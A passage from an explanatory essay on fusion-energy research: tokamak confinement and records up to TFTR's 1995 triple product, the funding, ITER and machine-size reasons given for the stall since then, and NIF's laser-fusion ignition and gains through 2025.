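One such source is a beam of fast atoms. Charged particles can't easily cross the magnetic field, so the machine accelerates ions, turns them back into neutral atoms and shoots those in. Inside the plasma they lose their electrons again, the field traps them, and they pass their energy to the plasma through collisions. *JT-60 Project* (Suzuki, 1987) describes 14 injectors that together delivered 20 MW of neutral atoms from 72 MW of ions. JT-60 also had two radio-wave heating systems. One worked at 110–130 MHz, about twice the frequency at which hydrogen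 ions circled the field lines, and ions can absorb energy from a wave at twice that frequency.

PLT set ion-temperature records with both methods. Meade dates the first 5.8 keV plasma to 1978 and the first at 7 keV to 1980. Theorists had feared since the early 1970s that a new kind of instability would prevent such temperatures, and these results eased that fear. PLT did not raise the triple-product record, because its hot plasmas were much less dense than the Alcators'.

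In 1981, experiments with outside heating showed that confinement got worse as heating power increased. This threatened the goal of breakeven for TFTR, JET and JT-60, which governments had approved before the supporting research was complete and which were already under construction. According to Meade, the plans for these machines increased plasma current from the 0.3 million amperes of earlier tokamaks to 3–7 million, plasma volume from 1 cubic metre to 35–100, and outside heating from 0.1 MW to 20–40 MW.

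### H-mode and supershots

Part of the rise came from a chance discovery in 1982 at ASDEX, a tokamak in Garching, West Germany. Above a certain heating power, the plasma jumped to a state with about twice the confinement time, called the high-confinement mode, or H-mode. In this state, turbulence dies down in a thin layer at the plasma's edge, which then acts as insulation and lets pressure build up behind it. Coils in ASDEX steered the outermost field lines into a separate chamber, called a divertor, which kept the main plasma away from the wall.

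Other tokamaks, including JET, soon reached H-mode. According to IFP, JT-60 could not reach it, for reasons its operators did not understand, until it was rebuilt as JT-60U.

TFTR's operators found another way in 1986, when they cleaned the vessel unusually thoroughly and the confinement time doubled. The carbon tiles on the wall had been soaking up fuel and releasing it as cold gas into the edge of the plasma. With the tiles clean, most of the new fuel came from the heating beams, which carried it hot into the centre. These shots, which the team named "supershots", raised temperature and confinement time together. TFTR's 1995 record came from a shot developed from them.

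Wall materials also affected the plasma's temperature. Heavy metal atoms from the wall radiate strongly in a hot plasma, whereas light carbon atoms lose their few electrons and radiate much less. JT-60 started with coated metal surfaces, and by 1987 its team had replaced some of them with graphite.

### The law of confinement

The standard formula for the confinement time of a tokamak in H-mode is a statistical fit to measurements from many machines. It has the awkward name IPB98(y,2), after the ITER Physics Basis, a survey of tokamak physics from the late 1990s:

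**τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × R^1.97 × κ^0.78 × ε^0.58 × M^0.19**

The table defines each variable and applies the formula to ITER's design values. The last column shows how the confinement time changes if one variable doubles and the rest stay the same.

| Variable | ITER's value | Factor in the formula | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, plasma current (million amperes) | 15 | 12.4 | × 1.91 |
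| B, magnetic field along the ring (tesla) | 5.3 | 1.28 | × 1.11 |
| n, average electron density (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | 10.1 | 2.58 | × 1.33 |
| P, heating power less radiation from the core (MW) | 87 | 0.0459 | × 0.62 |
| R, radius of the ring (metres) | 6.2 | 36.4 | × 3.92 |
| κ, cross-section's area relative to a circle of the same width | 1.7 | 1.51 | × 1.72 |
| ε, half the plasma's width divided by R | 0.32 | 0.52 | × 1.49 |
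| M, average mass of the fuel nuclei (atomic mass units) | 2.5 | 1.19 | × 1.14 |

Multiplying the eight factors by 0.0562 gives 3.6 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected 3.7 seconds for ITER, compared with 0.8 seconds in JET's record shot of 1991.

The confinement time, τ, increases mainly with the size of the machine and the current in the plasma, and it decreases with the heating power, P. More heating makes the temperature fall more steeply from the centre of the plasma to the edge, which drives stronger turbulence that carries heat out faster. The stored heat is P × τ, and because τ falls as P rises, doubling the power raises the stored heat by only 24 per cent.

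Within the range where this law applies, doubling the heating at a fixed density raises the temperature by 24 per cent but cuts the confinement time by 38 per cent, so the triple product falls by 23 per cent. Heating a cold plasma is still worthwhile, because D-T fuel barely reacts at 1 or 2 keV, but the drop in triple product helps explain why the Alcators, with no outside heating, could hold the record for so long.

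The formula summarizes results from past machines and doesn't explain the turbulence. ITER is also about twice the size of any machine used to derive the formula, so the 3.6 seconds is an extrapolation.

### Gains that work only once

Some of these causes can't be repeated. The switch from Model C to a tokamak was a one-time gain of a factor of 200. H-mode doubled the confinement time at a given heating power, and because the plasma then also stored twice the heat, the triple product rose about fourfold. In 1991 a team at General Atomics in California found a still better mode, called VH-mode, but no one could schedule such a discovery. Wall cleaning also has a limit, because it can't help further once the impurities are gone.

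Temperature is the largest of these one-time gains. The triple product that D-T fuel needs is lowest at about 15 keV. Reaching that temperature from T-3's 0.3 keV took 5.6 doublings, and reaching TFTR's 43 keV took another 1.5 but added little to the fusion gain. Temperature therefore accounts for about 7 of the triple product's 15 doublings between 1969 and 1995, and further increases would not help a future machine.

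The remaining factors are density and confinement time. Under the law, confinement time falls as heating power rises. To hold a given density and temperature, a machine needs enough heating to replace the heat that leaks out. Better confinement reduces the heating needed, which lengthens the confinement time further. A change that would lengthen the confinement time by 10 per cent at fixed power therefore lengthens it by 36 per cent at fixed density and temperature.

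The current matters as well. A tokamak of a given shape can carry a stable current roughly in proportion to its size times its magnetic field. Putting both effects into the formula gives, at fixed density and temperature:

**τ ∝ R^2.7 × B^3.5**

Doubling every dimension of the machine lengthens the confinement time 6.4-fold but makes the volume eight times larger. Doubling the magnetic field lengthens the confinement time 11-fold but quadruples the magnetic forces on the coils. Strengthening the field is therefore the better option if someone can build the magnets.

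### What each doubling cost

Wurzel and Hsu note that experts commonly blame the slowdown near Q = 1 on the cost of the machines. Among the large tokamaks, JET offers the best evidence on cost. Physics Today's *JET starts up at Culham Laboratory* (1983) puts the cost of JET's five-year construction at £175 million, about $340 million at the average exchange rate of those years.

Other published figures for JET cover different things:

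- Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament, gives £56 million at March 1975 prices for construction and initial operation. That figure used an official exchange rate that overvalued the pound, and British prices more than doubled by 1980, so most of the apparent overrun is not real.
- Sheffield (1983), in *The Joint European Torus*, gives $700–800 million up to 1986, including operation.
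- Hansard (1984) gives about £600 million in cash for the whole project from 1978 to 1990, more than three times the construction cost.
- Fusion Energy Base's *JET (Joint European Torus)* lists $438 million, with no price year.

Comparable costs for the earlier record machines are too scarce to calculate the cost of every doubling, but a rough upper limit for one early machine still shows which way the cost per doubling moved. Princeton's ST raised T-3's record 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings. Princeton converted Model C into ST in six months, so the conversion is very unlikely to have cost more than a full year of the American fusion budget, which was just under $24 million in 1967. That limit is about $65 million in 1981 prices, or $18 million per doubling.

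JET raised Alcator C's record fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, at nearly $150 million per doubling. That is at least eight times ST's cost per doubling in real terms. If the Alcators are left out, JET's record is compared with PLT's, which it exceeded 190 times over. Each doubling then cost about $45 million, still at least two and a half times ST's figure. However, ST reused parts of Model C that would have had to be bought for a new machine.

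These figures also consider JET alone, although governments built TFTR and JT-60 in parallel with it and for much the same goal. Together the three machines raised the record triple product to 6.6 times Alcator C's. If TFTR and JT-60 each cost as much as JET, which is only a guess, the three together cost about $375 million per doubling.

Large machines also took far longer to plan and build. According to Sheffield, the head of the Culham laboratory suggested a European ignition experiment in June 1970, and the JET design team finished its conceptual design in 1975. The member countries then argued over where to build it, nearly ended the project in 1977, and approved construction in 1978. JET first ran in June 1983, and its record shot came in November 1991, 21 years after the first suggestion.

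## Why have magnetic machines set no record since the 1990s?

TFTR's February 1995 record of 7.9 × 10²⁰ keV s per cubic metre still stood at the end of November 2026. The tables in Wurzel and Hsu's update, published in August 2025, contain no higher value from a magnetic machine, and no laboratory has announced one since. Recent announcements concern other goals. For example, World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) reports that a British tokamak reached its highest plasma pressure so far and overcame some instabilities.

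The best results since 1998 are mostly far below the record:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | Share of TFTR's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | JT-60U, Japan | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 71% |
| 2008 | LHD, Japan (stellarator) | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7% |
| 2016 | Alcator C-Mod, MIT | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9% |
| 2017 | Wendelstein 7-X, Germany (stellarator) | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8% |
| 2021 | JET, England | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 28% |
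| 2023 | JET, England | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 18% |

People who follow fusion usually give one of four explanations: governments cut funding, ITER took the money that was left, the next machine had become too large and expensive, or laboratories stopped trying for records. These explanations overlap, but each implies a different sequence of events, so dates and budgets can help distinguish them.

### Lost funding

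The American budget is the best documented. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history from the research service of the US Congress, lists the funding for magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000. Some of the turning points are:

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 2000 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 33 | 126 |
| 1977 | 312 | 815 |
| 1984 | 471 | 739 |
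| 1988 | 335 | 464 |
| 1991 | 275 | 336 |
| 1995 | 373 | 411 |
| 1996 | 244 | 263 |
| 2000 | 250 | 250 |

In cash the budget peaked in 1984, but after inflation the peak came in 1977. By 1991 the program had about 40 per cent of its 1977 purchasing power. The cut of 1996 then removed another third in a single year. (Rowberg's text calls it a 40 per cent cut, which matches the Senate's proposal better than the final figure.)

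Congress raised the fusion budget during the energy crisis of the 1970s, sometimes above what the government requested. In the 1980s oil prices fell, and in 1984 a House committee complained about official statements that practical fusion was still 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the realisation that fusion was so far off was a turning point. Since the late 1980s Congress has set no target dates for fusion and has come to treat the program more as science than as energy development.

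The United States started no major new fusion machine for more than a decade after 1983, although its physicists proposed several:

| Proposed | Machine | Aim | Estimated cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Tokamak Fusion Core Experiment (TFCX) | 200 MW of fusion power, continuously | $1.7 billion | Cancelled as too expensive |
| 1986 | Compact Ignition Tokamak (CIT) | 400 MW for 5 seconds | $0.7 billion | Withdrawn in 1989 |
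| 1990 | Burning Plasma Experiment (BPX) | A larger CIT with a less ambitious goal | More than CIT | Cancelled in September 1991 |
| 1992 | Tokamak Physics Experiment (TPX) | Continuous operation | – | Ended by the 1996 budget cut |

Princeton shut down TFTR itself in 1997, after about 1,000 shots with tritium. That left the country with two medium-sized tokamaks.

The most interesting loss was CIT, which was to be a small machine with a strong magnetic field, like the Alcators. Congress refused to fund its construction in 1988, citing the budget, and the Department of Energy withdrew it the following year because nobody could guarantee that it would ignite. Meade, who led the design of a similar machine, later calculated that CIT would have reached a gain of 35, even with confinement 8 per cent worse than the standard law predicts. He counts CIT among the "critical opportunities" that magnetic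 fusion missed. His calculation applies the law to a higher gain than those it was fitted to, so it shows that the design was reasonable, not that it would have worked.

### The 1976 plan and "fusion never"

A chart that has circulated online since 2012 makes the strongest popular case for blaming the budget. It compares actual American spending with a plan from July 1976 by the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the fusion program. The plan gave five levels of spending and the date when each might produce a demonstration reactor:

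| Level of spending | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Roughly the level of the late 1970s | Possibly never |

The chart labels the lowest level "fusion never". Rowberg's figures support the comparison, since the budget after inflation was below its 1978 level in every later year up to 2000.

A follow-up study for Congress in 1979 estimated costs for two of the dates. A demonstration plant would cost $12.1 billion if it was to run by 1995 and $11.9 billion if it was to run by 2000, in 1981 dollars. Congress wrote the later date into law in 1980, but from 1981 to 2000 it provided only about $5.0 billion in the same dollars, roughly two-fifths of the cost of the slower plan.

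The United States never funded the plan, so the missed dates are not fair evidence that fusion research failed. Rowberg says that with full funding, a demonstration plant might have run on time.

That is harder to believe, because the planners were also too optimistic about the parts that did get money. In 1971 officials told Congress that they could demonstrate fusion's scientific feasibility by 1980 with adequate funding, and Congress gave them more than they had requested. TFTR was meant to demonstrate this by reaching breakeven. The government built it, ran it for 15 years and supplied it with tritium, but its best gain was 0.28. A plan that expected breakeven from TFTR and then a reactor a few years later would have needed at least one more large machine than it included.

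American cuts also can't explain why neither Europe nor Japan had built a successor to JET or JT-60U by 2000. Worldwide spending was nearly $1.3 billion a year in the early 1980s, according to IFP, and the American share was only about a third. By 2000 the European and Japanese programs were both considerably larger than the American one. Private investors didn't contribute large sums until much later. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports the latest increase.

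### Waiting for ITER

Europe and Japan were relying on ITER for a larger tokamak. The project goes back to a 1985 summit in Geneva, where the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to Ronald Reagan that their countries develop fusion together. Europe and Japan joined them, and detailed design began in 1992.

By 1998 the partners had designed a tokamak that would ignite, produce 1,500 MW of fusion power and cost about $10 billion, but they could not agree to build it. New theoretical work, much of it American, had raised doubts about the design's performance. Congress questioned whether the partners would pay their shares and whether the tokamak was the right machine, and it ordered the United States to leave the project.

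The remaining partners reduced the radius from about 8 metres to 6.2, dropped the ignition requirement and aimed for a gain of 10 at around half the cost. The United States returned in 2003. Seven members, including China, India, South Korea and Russia, signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006, 21 years after the Geneva summit.

In 2005, supporters of the smaller design expected construction to cost about €5 billion. By 2024 the estimate had passed €20 billion, and a new schedule that year added another €5 billion.

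The expected start of D-T operation has moved back faster than time has passed:

| Date of estimate | D-T operation expected | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 2022 | 13 |
| 2022 | mid-2030s | about 13 |
| 2024 | 2039 | 15 |

The 2009 date comes from Meade, who already suspected that 2027 was more likely. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* gives the 2024 schedule. Workers are to close the cryostat, the vacuum container around the whole machine, in 2033. Experiments with deuterium are due in 2035, operation at full current and magnetic field in 2036, and a gain of 10 in 2044.

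Part of the delay came from faulty components. Some of the nine sectors of the steel vessel that holds the plasma had misshapen edges where welders were to join them. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields had also cracked from corrosion, so the project replaced them all. Barabaschi, who heads ITER, says the project has done much better since then. Preparing and installing one section of the machine took 18 months in 2021 and 6.5 months in 2025.

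News from 2026 supports him. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth of the nine sections was installed in July, almost six months early. The seventh followed on 25–26 November. The last two are due by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Even then, six years of welding, wiring and fitting out will remain before the cryostat closes.

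If ITER works as designed, it will set a new record, with a triple product more than nine times TFTR's. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected density of 10²⁰ per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, which multiply to 7.4 × 10²¹ keV s/m³.

### Did ITER displace other machines?

The United States government dropped CIT in 1989 and BPX in 1991, before detailed design work on ITER had begun, so the timing does not support the idea that ITER displaced them. But ITER did weaken the case for TPX, which was meant to complement it. In 1993 a Senate committee warned that money spent on TPX might be wasted if other countries did not commit to building ITER.

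The American withdrawal also provides a rough test of whether ITER had been crowding out a domestic machine. If it had, one might have appeared once the United States stopped contributing. The fusion budget stayed between $230 million and $250 million from 1998 to 2000. American physicists studied an improved version of CIT, called FIRE, but the government never built it. The test is weak because the budget had just been cut, and five years is a short time to approve a large tokamak.

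The explanation works better for Europe and Japan. Both had money, experienced teams and a large tokamak, and both chose ITER as the next step. The only other large tokamak they have built since is JT-60SA in Japan, a joint project to support ITER. It started up in 2023, and its magnetic field is only about 2.25 tesla, so it is poorly suited to breaking TFTR's record. China and South Korea joined ITER in 2003, and the superconducting tokamaks they completed at home a few years later were much smaller.

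The choice made sense for each member, since none wanted to pay for such a machine alone. But it left only one public project that could beat the record, and there was no substitute when that project ran late. In the 1980s, TFTR, JET and JT-60 pursued the same goal in parallel, so a delay to one would have mattered much less.

### The size of the next step

In a letter to Inference (2022), the MIT physicist Ian Hutchinson offers a simpler reason for the lack of new records. His rule of thumb is that a tokamak can come close to ignition only if its magnetic field in tesla multiplied by its radius in metres exceeds roughly 20. Ions circle the magnetic field lines, and a stronger field makes the circles smaller. A larger product therefore means that more of these circles fit across the plasma, so heat takes longer to leak out.

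JET's triple product was about 10, and TFTR and JT-60U reached similar values. No tokamak has exceeded them since. ITER will reach about 30, and SPARC, a private American tokamak under construction, will reach about 22.

Hutchinson presents the rule as a drastic simplification, but it matches the record well. It also agrees with the confinement law, in which increasing the field and the size are the two most effective ways to lengthen the confinement time at a given density and temperature. Hutchinson accepts that the maximum performance of magnetic machines has "arguably been stagnant since the 1990s", and attributes this to the lack of a bigger machine.

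This moves the question back a step, to why nobody built one. The usual answer is cost. Dividing each machine's estimated cost by the American fusion budget of the time gives a rough measure of how hard it was to afford:

| Machine | Budget year | Estimated cost | Years of the US fusion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | 1976 | $215 million | 1.4 |
| TFCX | 1984 | $1.7 billion | 3.6 |
| CIT | 1986 | $0.7 billion | 1.8 |
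| ITER, first design | 1998 | $10 billion | 43 |

ITER cost far more than any national program could afford. Even a quarter share would have taken almost 11 years of the American fusion budget. But CIT would have taken only a slightly larger share of the budget than TFTR had. By these figures, a machine capable of beating the record could have been affordable.

The estimates probably understate CIT's cost. They were made before construction, when estimates are usually too low, and its successor, BPX, was already expected to cost more. CIT's backers also sought funding at a worse time than TFTR's. When Congress approved TFTR, the fusion budget was about to double, whereas CIT had to compete with TFTR's running costs in a shrinking budget.

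By 2000 funding had become a bigger problem. A federal panel estimated in 1999 that a machine at the last stage before a demonstration reactor would cost $0.5–3 billion to build and $50–300 million a year to run. At the upper end, the running costs alone would have exceeded the entire US fusion budget.

### Other aims

JET kept running until December 2023 and could have tried for another record, but its last two D-T campaigns were meant chiefly to sustain fusion for longer and to rehearse ITER's operation. JET produced 59 megajoules of fusion energy in one shot in 2021 and 69 megajoules in another in 2023, compared with 22 megajoules in its best shot of 1997.

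The two later shots had gains of 0.33 and 0.37, about half of JET's 1997 record of 0.63. JET set that record during a brief peak in fusion power, while the 59-megajoule shot averaged 10 MW over five seconds. The later shots also had lower triple products. The 2021 plasma had twice the density of JET's 1991 record shot, but little more than half the temperature and less than a third of the confinement time.

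JET had also changed its wall. The carbon tiles of the 1990s helped produce good plasmas, but carbon traps tritium, which a reactor needs as fuel. JET's operators therefore replaced the carbon with beryllium and tungsten, the materials then planned for ITER. ITER has since dropped beryllium and will use tungsten throughout. This makes its plasma harder to keep clean, because a plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium.

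With its new wall, JET returned to roughly its 1997 performance, which Hutchinson calls "major progress" and Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist, calls "stagnation and retreat". Jassby excludes the many JET reactions that came from fast particles in the heating beams, because they can't be scaled up to a high gain. Without them, he estimates, JET's sustained gain in 2021 was no more than 0.2, somewhat worse than in 1997. Jassby is right that JET's triple product fell, but a record set with carbon walls would have been of limited use because a reactor can't have them.

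Other laboratories have concentrated on how long a plasma lasts, which the triple product does not measure:

- In January 2025 the Chinese tokamak EAST held a plasma in H-mode for 1,066 seconds, nearly 18 minutes.
- Three weeks later the French tokamak WEST sustained a plasma for 1,337 seconds, with 2 MW of heating.
- In May 2025 the German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X set a record triple product for long plasmas, which it sustained for 43 seconds. The team reported that this exceeded the best tokamak values for plasmas of that length.

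These machines are far below the overall record. The highest triple product that Wurzel and Hsu list for EAST, from 2015, is 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 1/80 of TFTR's. But TFTR could not have sustained a plasma for as long as EAST has, because its copper coils would have overheated within seconds. EAST, WEST and Wendelstein 7-X have superconducting coils, which can run continuously.

The record stopped rising before the laboratories changed their aims, although that change does account for JET's low values in the 2020s. In the 1990s the teams at TFTR, JET and JT-60U were all still pursuing high performance, yet between November 1991 and the end of the decade they raised the record by only 30 per cent on Wurzel and Hsu's figures. Even on the Japanese figure for JT-60U, the record has not risen since August 1996. The laboratories turned to long pulses and new walls after they had got most of the performance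 they could from machines of that size.

### Money or physics?

Lost funding cannot fully explain the lack of new records, because growth in the triple product slowed before funding did. The United States spent about $3.3 billion on magnetic fusion from 1969 to 1978, in 2000 dollars, and the world record doubled ten times. The record doubled fewer than five times from 1979 to 1991, even though the country spent $7.9 billion.

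The comparison is crude because Soviet, French and European machines set some of these records, and part of the money spent before 1978 went into building TFTR, which first ran in 1982. But counting TFTR's early costs in the later period would only widen the gap.

If the two Alcators are excluded, the slowdown doesn't begin until the mid-1980s, at about the time of the first budget cuts. But by then governments had already paid for TFTR, JET and JT-60 out of their peak budgets, and together these machines raised the record less than sevenfold. ITER can't have caused the slowdown either, since its detailed design began only in 1992.

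Money and ITER matter much more in explaining the complete halt after the mid-1990s. Existing tokamaks had reached their limits, and the next rise required a stronger field or a larger radius. The United States had a fairly affordable candidate, CIT, but gave it up, partly to save money and partly because it wanted a guarantee that no experiment could provide. Europe and Japan waited for ITER. If the United States had funded fusion at the level of the 1976 plan, or insisted less on certainty in 1989, the record would probably have risen again around 2000, though perhaps at the slower pace of the 1980s.

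For the same reason, thirty years without a record are poor evidence of a physical limit. To show that confinement stops improving with size and field, someone would have to run a larger machine with a stronger field, and nobody has yet done so. There is also no direct evidence that the confinement law still holds at ITER's scale. Testing the law does not require tritium, so ITER's deuterium experiments at full current and field, now due in 2036, could provide the first such evidence three years before D-T operation begins.

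## Did laser fusion continue the rise?

Laser fusion's triple products belong on a separate curve from those of tokamaks, although on a chart by date they seem to continue the tokamaks' rise. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) passed TFTR's record in 2014, and in 2017 it reached 1.7 × 10²² keV s per cubic metre, about 22 times TFTR's value. But the 2017 shot released only 3 per cent as much fusion energy as the laser had delivered, a gain of 0.03, whereas TFTR's record shot had a gain of 0.16. The laser curve effectively ended in August 2021, when NIF's fuel ignited.

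### From laser light to fusion

The most direct way to compress a fuel pellet is to shine a laser on it from all sides. The surface turns to plasma and flies outward, which pushes the rest of the pellet inward, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. OMEGA, a laser at the University of Rochester, works this way.

NIF heats the pellet indirectly. The pellet is a diamond capsule about 2 millimetres wide, lined with frozen D-T fuel, at the centre of a metal can about a centimetre high. NIF's 192 laser beams enter the can through holes in the ends and heat its inner walls to more than 3 million degrees. The walls give off X-rays, which strip the surface from the capsule.

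The fuel implodes at about 400 kilometres per second. When it collides with itself at the centre, its kinetic energy turns into heat and pressure. Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams (2022) explain in *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* that only about a tenth of the fuel becomes hot at first, which reduces the energy the laser must supply. The rest forms a colder, denser shell around this hot spot. Alpha particles from the hot spot heat the inner surface of the shell until it fuses too, and the burn spreads outward.

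The hot spot loses heat through X-rays and conduction, as a magnetically confined plasma does, but it also cools by expanding, so the burn has to spread quickly.

### From Nova to NIF

John Nuckolls, who began the work on laser fusion at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, predicted in the 1960s that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The first shot with a gain above 1 took 2 million joules. Livermore's current director, Kim Budil, recalled Nuckolls's prediction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

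Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) reports that the Janus laser delivered 10 joules in 1974 and Shiva delivered 10,200 in 1977. Shiva's infrared light produced fast electrons that heated the fuel too early, making it hard to compress. Nova, in use by 1986, could convert its light to ultraviolet and deliver up to 40,000 joules. Livermore started building NIF in 1997 and designed it for 1.8 million joules (1.8 MJ), 45 times Nova's maximum.

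Wurzel and Hsu list these successive records for laser fusion:

| Date | Laser | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Nova | 0.9 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2007 | OMEGA | 2.0 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2009 | OMEGA | 1.8 | 4.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2013 | OMEGA | 2.8 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| March 2014 | NIF | 5.5 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| June 2017 | NIF | 4.5 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| August 2017 | NIF | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² |

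The record triple product for laser fusion rose 68-fold in 23 years, doubling every 3.8 years on average. But most of that rise came in a single 17-fold jump, when NIF replaced OMEGA as the record holder. The record rose only 2.6-fold in the 19 years before that jump, and it rose by about half in the three years after. As with the tokamaks, the large gain needed a much larger machine.

NIF did not work well at first. In its first D-T campaign, in 2011 and 2012, no shot released more than about 2,500 joules of fusion energy. Plasma inside the can scattered the laser light, so the X-rays pushed unevenly on the capsule. Small ripples on the capsule also grew during the implosion and mixed capsule material into the fuel, where it radiated heat away. The team then strengthened the early part of the laser pulse. This compressed the fuel less but made the implosion more stable, and the yield rose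 to 25,000 joules. The yield reached 53,000 joules in August 2017, with diamond capsules and less gas in the can.

### Ignition with a lower triple product

On 8 August 2021 a NIF shot released 1.37 MJ, about 25 times as much as the 2017 record shot, with a slightly lower triple product:

| | August 2017 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (keV) | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Pressure (billion bar) | 360 | 561 |
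| Burn time (trillionths of a second) | 154 | 89 |
| Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Triple product needed to ignite at that temperature | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.9 × 10²² |
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.7 |

The triple product is proportional to pressure times burn time. The pressure was 56 per cent higher in 2021, but the burn time was 42 per cent shorter, which made the product about 10 per cent lower. Fusion heated the fuel, which raised the pressure, and the higher pressure blew the fuel apart sooner.

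The thresholds in the table are three times those given by the simple ignition formula, which assumes that all the alpha particles' energy heats the fuel. In a real implosion, only about half of that energy has arrived by the moment of fastest burning, and about 7 per cent of it misses the hot spot. In simulations, the burn spreads only if the alpha particles have by then deposited 1.4 times the heat stored in the hot spot. Together these corrections multiply the threshold by 2 × 1.4 / 0.93, or 3.0.

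By this test, the 2017 shot reached about three quarters of what it needed to ignite, while the 2021 shot reached nearly twice what it needed. The comparison slightly overstates the difference between the shots, because ignition itself caused much of the high temperature in 2021.

A shot in February 2021 is a better guide to how close NIF had been. It reached 5.7 keV and a triple product of 1.3 × 10²², and released 0.17 MJ. Before August the team narrowed the holes in the can so that fewer X-rays escaped, and used the energy this saved to keep the laser at full power for longer. They also fitted a thinner filling tube and made capsules with far fewer defects. In the August shot, the triple product was about a fifth higher than in February. The fusion energy was eight times as high, and more than double what the team had expected.

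The August shot met all nine formulations of Lawson's ignition criterion that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues checked, but not the National Academies' definition of ignition, which requires a gain above 1. The next few attempts to repeat the shot produced a third to a half of its energy, which suggests the design had almost no margin.

After ignition, the energy released depends on how much of the shell burns before the fuel flies apart. NIF's earlier shots burned less than 0.3 per cent of their fuel, the August 2021 shot burned 1.9 per cent, and by 2025 the figure was close to 12 per cent. The triple product describes only the hot spot, so it does not reflect this improvement. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's triple-product series in August 2021 and plot gain instead.

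### The gains since 2021

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The December 2022 shot was the first fusion experiment of any kind with a gain above 1 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). The two shots of 2025 shared a newer capsule design. Earlier capsules shielded the fuel from X-rays with a layer of tungsten, but the layer's sharp edges encouraged mixing. In the new capsules, the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement between February and April to a better-made target and better laser delivery, small differences that still have large effects near the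 threshold.

NIF had exceeded a gain of 1 ten times by October 2025, according to *Lighting a Star on Earth—Again and Again* (American Physical Society, 2025). The record had not changed by March 2026, when *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reported on the facility's annual meeting. Livermore had announced no higher gain by early December.

One reason may be damage to the laser. Debris has been harming the optics nearest the target, so Livermore lowered the maximum energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ. NIF's director, Brunton, blames late funding for repairs. In *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), he planned to restore 2.05 MJ from about July 2026 and to decide in the following fiscal year whether to return to 2.2 MJ. A larger upgrade would add laser glass to empty amplifier slots and raise the energy to 2.6 MJ. Brunton expects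 it to start operating in 2032, if Congress provides the money, and to produce more than 30 MJ per shot, a gain of about 12.

From August 2021 to April 2025 the gain doubled about every year and a half, a pace that would have taken it to about 9 by December 2026. This trend is not a reliable replacement for the old curve, because part of the rise came from crossing the ignition threshold, which can happen only once, and the fuel limits the rest. If 8.6 MJ came from 12 per cent of the fuel, the whole pellet holds about 72 MJ. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues think that even the most efficient pellets will burn only a few tenths of their fuel. If the present pellet burned 30 per cent of its fuel, it would release about 22 MJ, a gain of 10. A higher gain would require more fuel, and probably a larger laser to compress it.

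### Counting the electricity

None of these gains counts the electricity that powers the laser. The December 2022 shot took about 300 MJ from the grid, according to Rao, in *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again*. The lead designer of that shot gives an even higher figure, more than 300–400 MJ, in Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*. The record shot of April 2025 used almost the same laser energy, so it probably needed about as much electricity. With the lower figure, its energy balance looks like this:

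| Stage | Energy (MJ) | Share of the electricity used |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the laser | 300 | 100% |
| Laser light reaching the target | 2.08 | 0.7% |
| Motion of the imploding fuel | about 0.02 | less than 0.01% |
| Fusion energy released | 8.6 | 3% |
| Electricity a power station could make from it | about 3 | 1% |

The last row assumes that a third of the heat becomes electricity. NIF has no equipment for generating any.

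Critics therefore object to calling such a shot a net energy gain. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, also wrote that a gain above 1 would not mean net energy in practice, and that their method was "not yet practical for fusion energy applications". To generate as much electricity as NIF's laser uses, each shot would have to release about 900 MJ of fusion energy, more than 12 times what the pellet would release if all its fuel fused.

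NIF's defenders reply that its builders designed it in the 1990s for weapons research, which depended on the energy reaching the target, and never meant it to save electricity. A laser that turned 10 per cent of its electricity into light would need about 21 MJ for the same shot. Recovering that electricity would take a gain of 30 instead of more than 400.

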